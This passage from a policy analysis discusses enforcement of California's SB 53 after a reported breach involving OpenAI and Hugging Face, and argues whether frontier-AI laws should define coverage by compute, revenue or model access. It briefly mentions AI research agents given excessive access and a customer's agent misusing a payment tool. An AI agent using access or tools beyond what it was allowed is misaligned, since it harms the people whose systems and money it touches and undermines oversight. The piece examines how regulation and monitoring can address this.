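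According to Xinhua, the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law. Neither depends on how much compute a model took to train, so a court could examine OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring without any access threshold, but only after the breach. The state is asking for court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count them differently, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

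Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state opened its formal investigation after Hugging Face and OpenAI had both announced the breach. A company that quietly gave its research agents too much access might go unnoticed.

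California could still ask for more detail. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, the state has yet to decide how much detail frameworks should include and how to handle incident reports. Those decisions may matter elsewhere, since Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

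### The case against access-based rules

Access is a poor basis for deciding which companies a law applies to. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute and revenue meet these criteria fairly well, but access meets them poorly because it can change in minutes and most of the evidence is in customers' private settings.

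A provider may not know what its model has been given access to. The EU Code therefore requires a description of how the model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". This wording can give providers a reason not to find out, but the Code also requires them to monitor models after release, including in their own products. Tracking every password that customers gave an agent, however, would require intrusive surveillance, and the records would be an obvious target for thieves.

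Access-based rules also make it harder to separate duties for models from duties for systems. The Code's safety chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", but providers must still consider the software they can reasonably foresee others building around a model. If a customer's agent misuses its payment tool, the provider can blame the customer for connecting it, and the customer can blame the provider for not testing it. New York's law expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else is responsible.

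These are good reasons to keep compute or revenue as the test for which companies the law covers, but they are much weaker objections to rules about what a covered company must do. A developer knows which tools it adds to its own products and can find out what its internal agents are able to change. California and New York could ask for that information in the quarterly summaries without changing who has to file them. When customers grant the access, it makes more sense to put the duty on them and limit it to dangerous uses, such as operating a power grid's switches.
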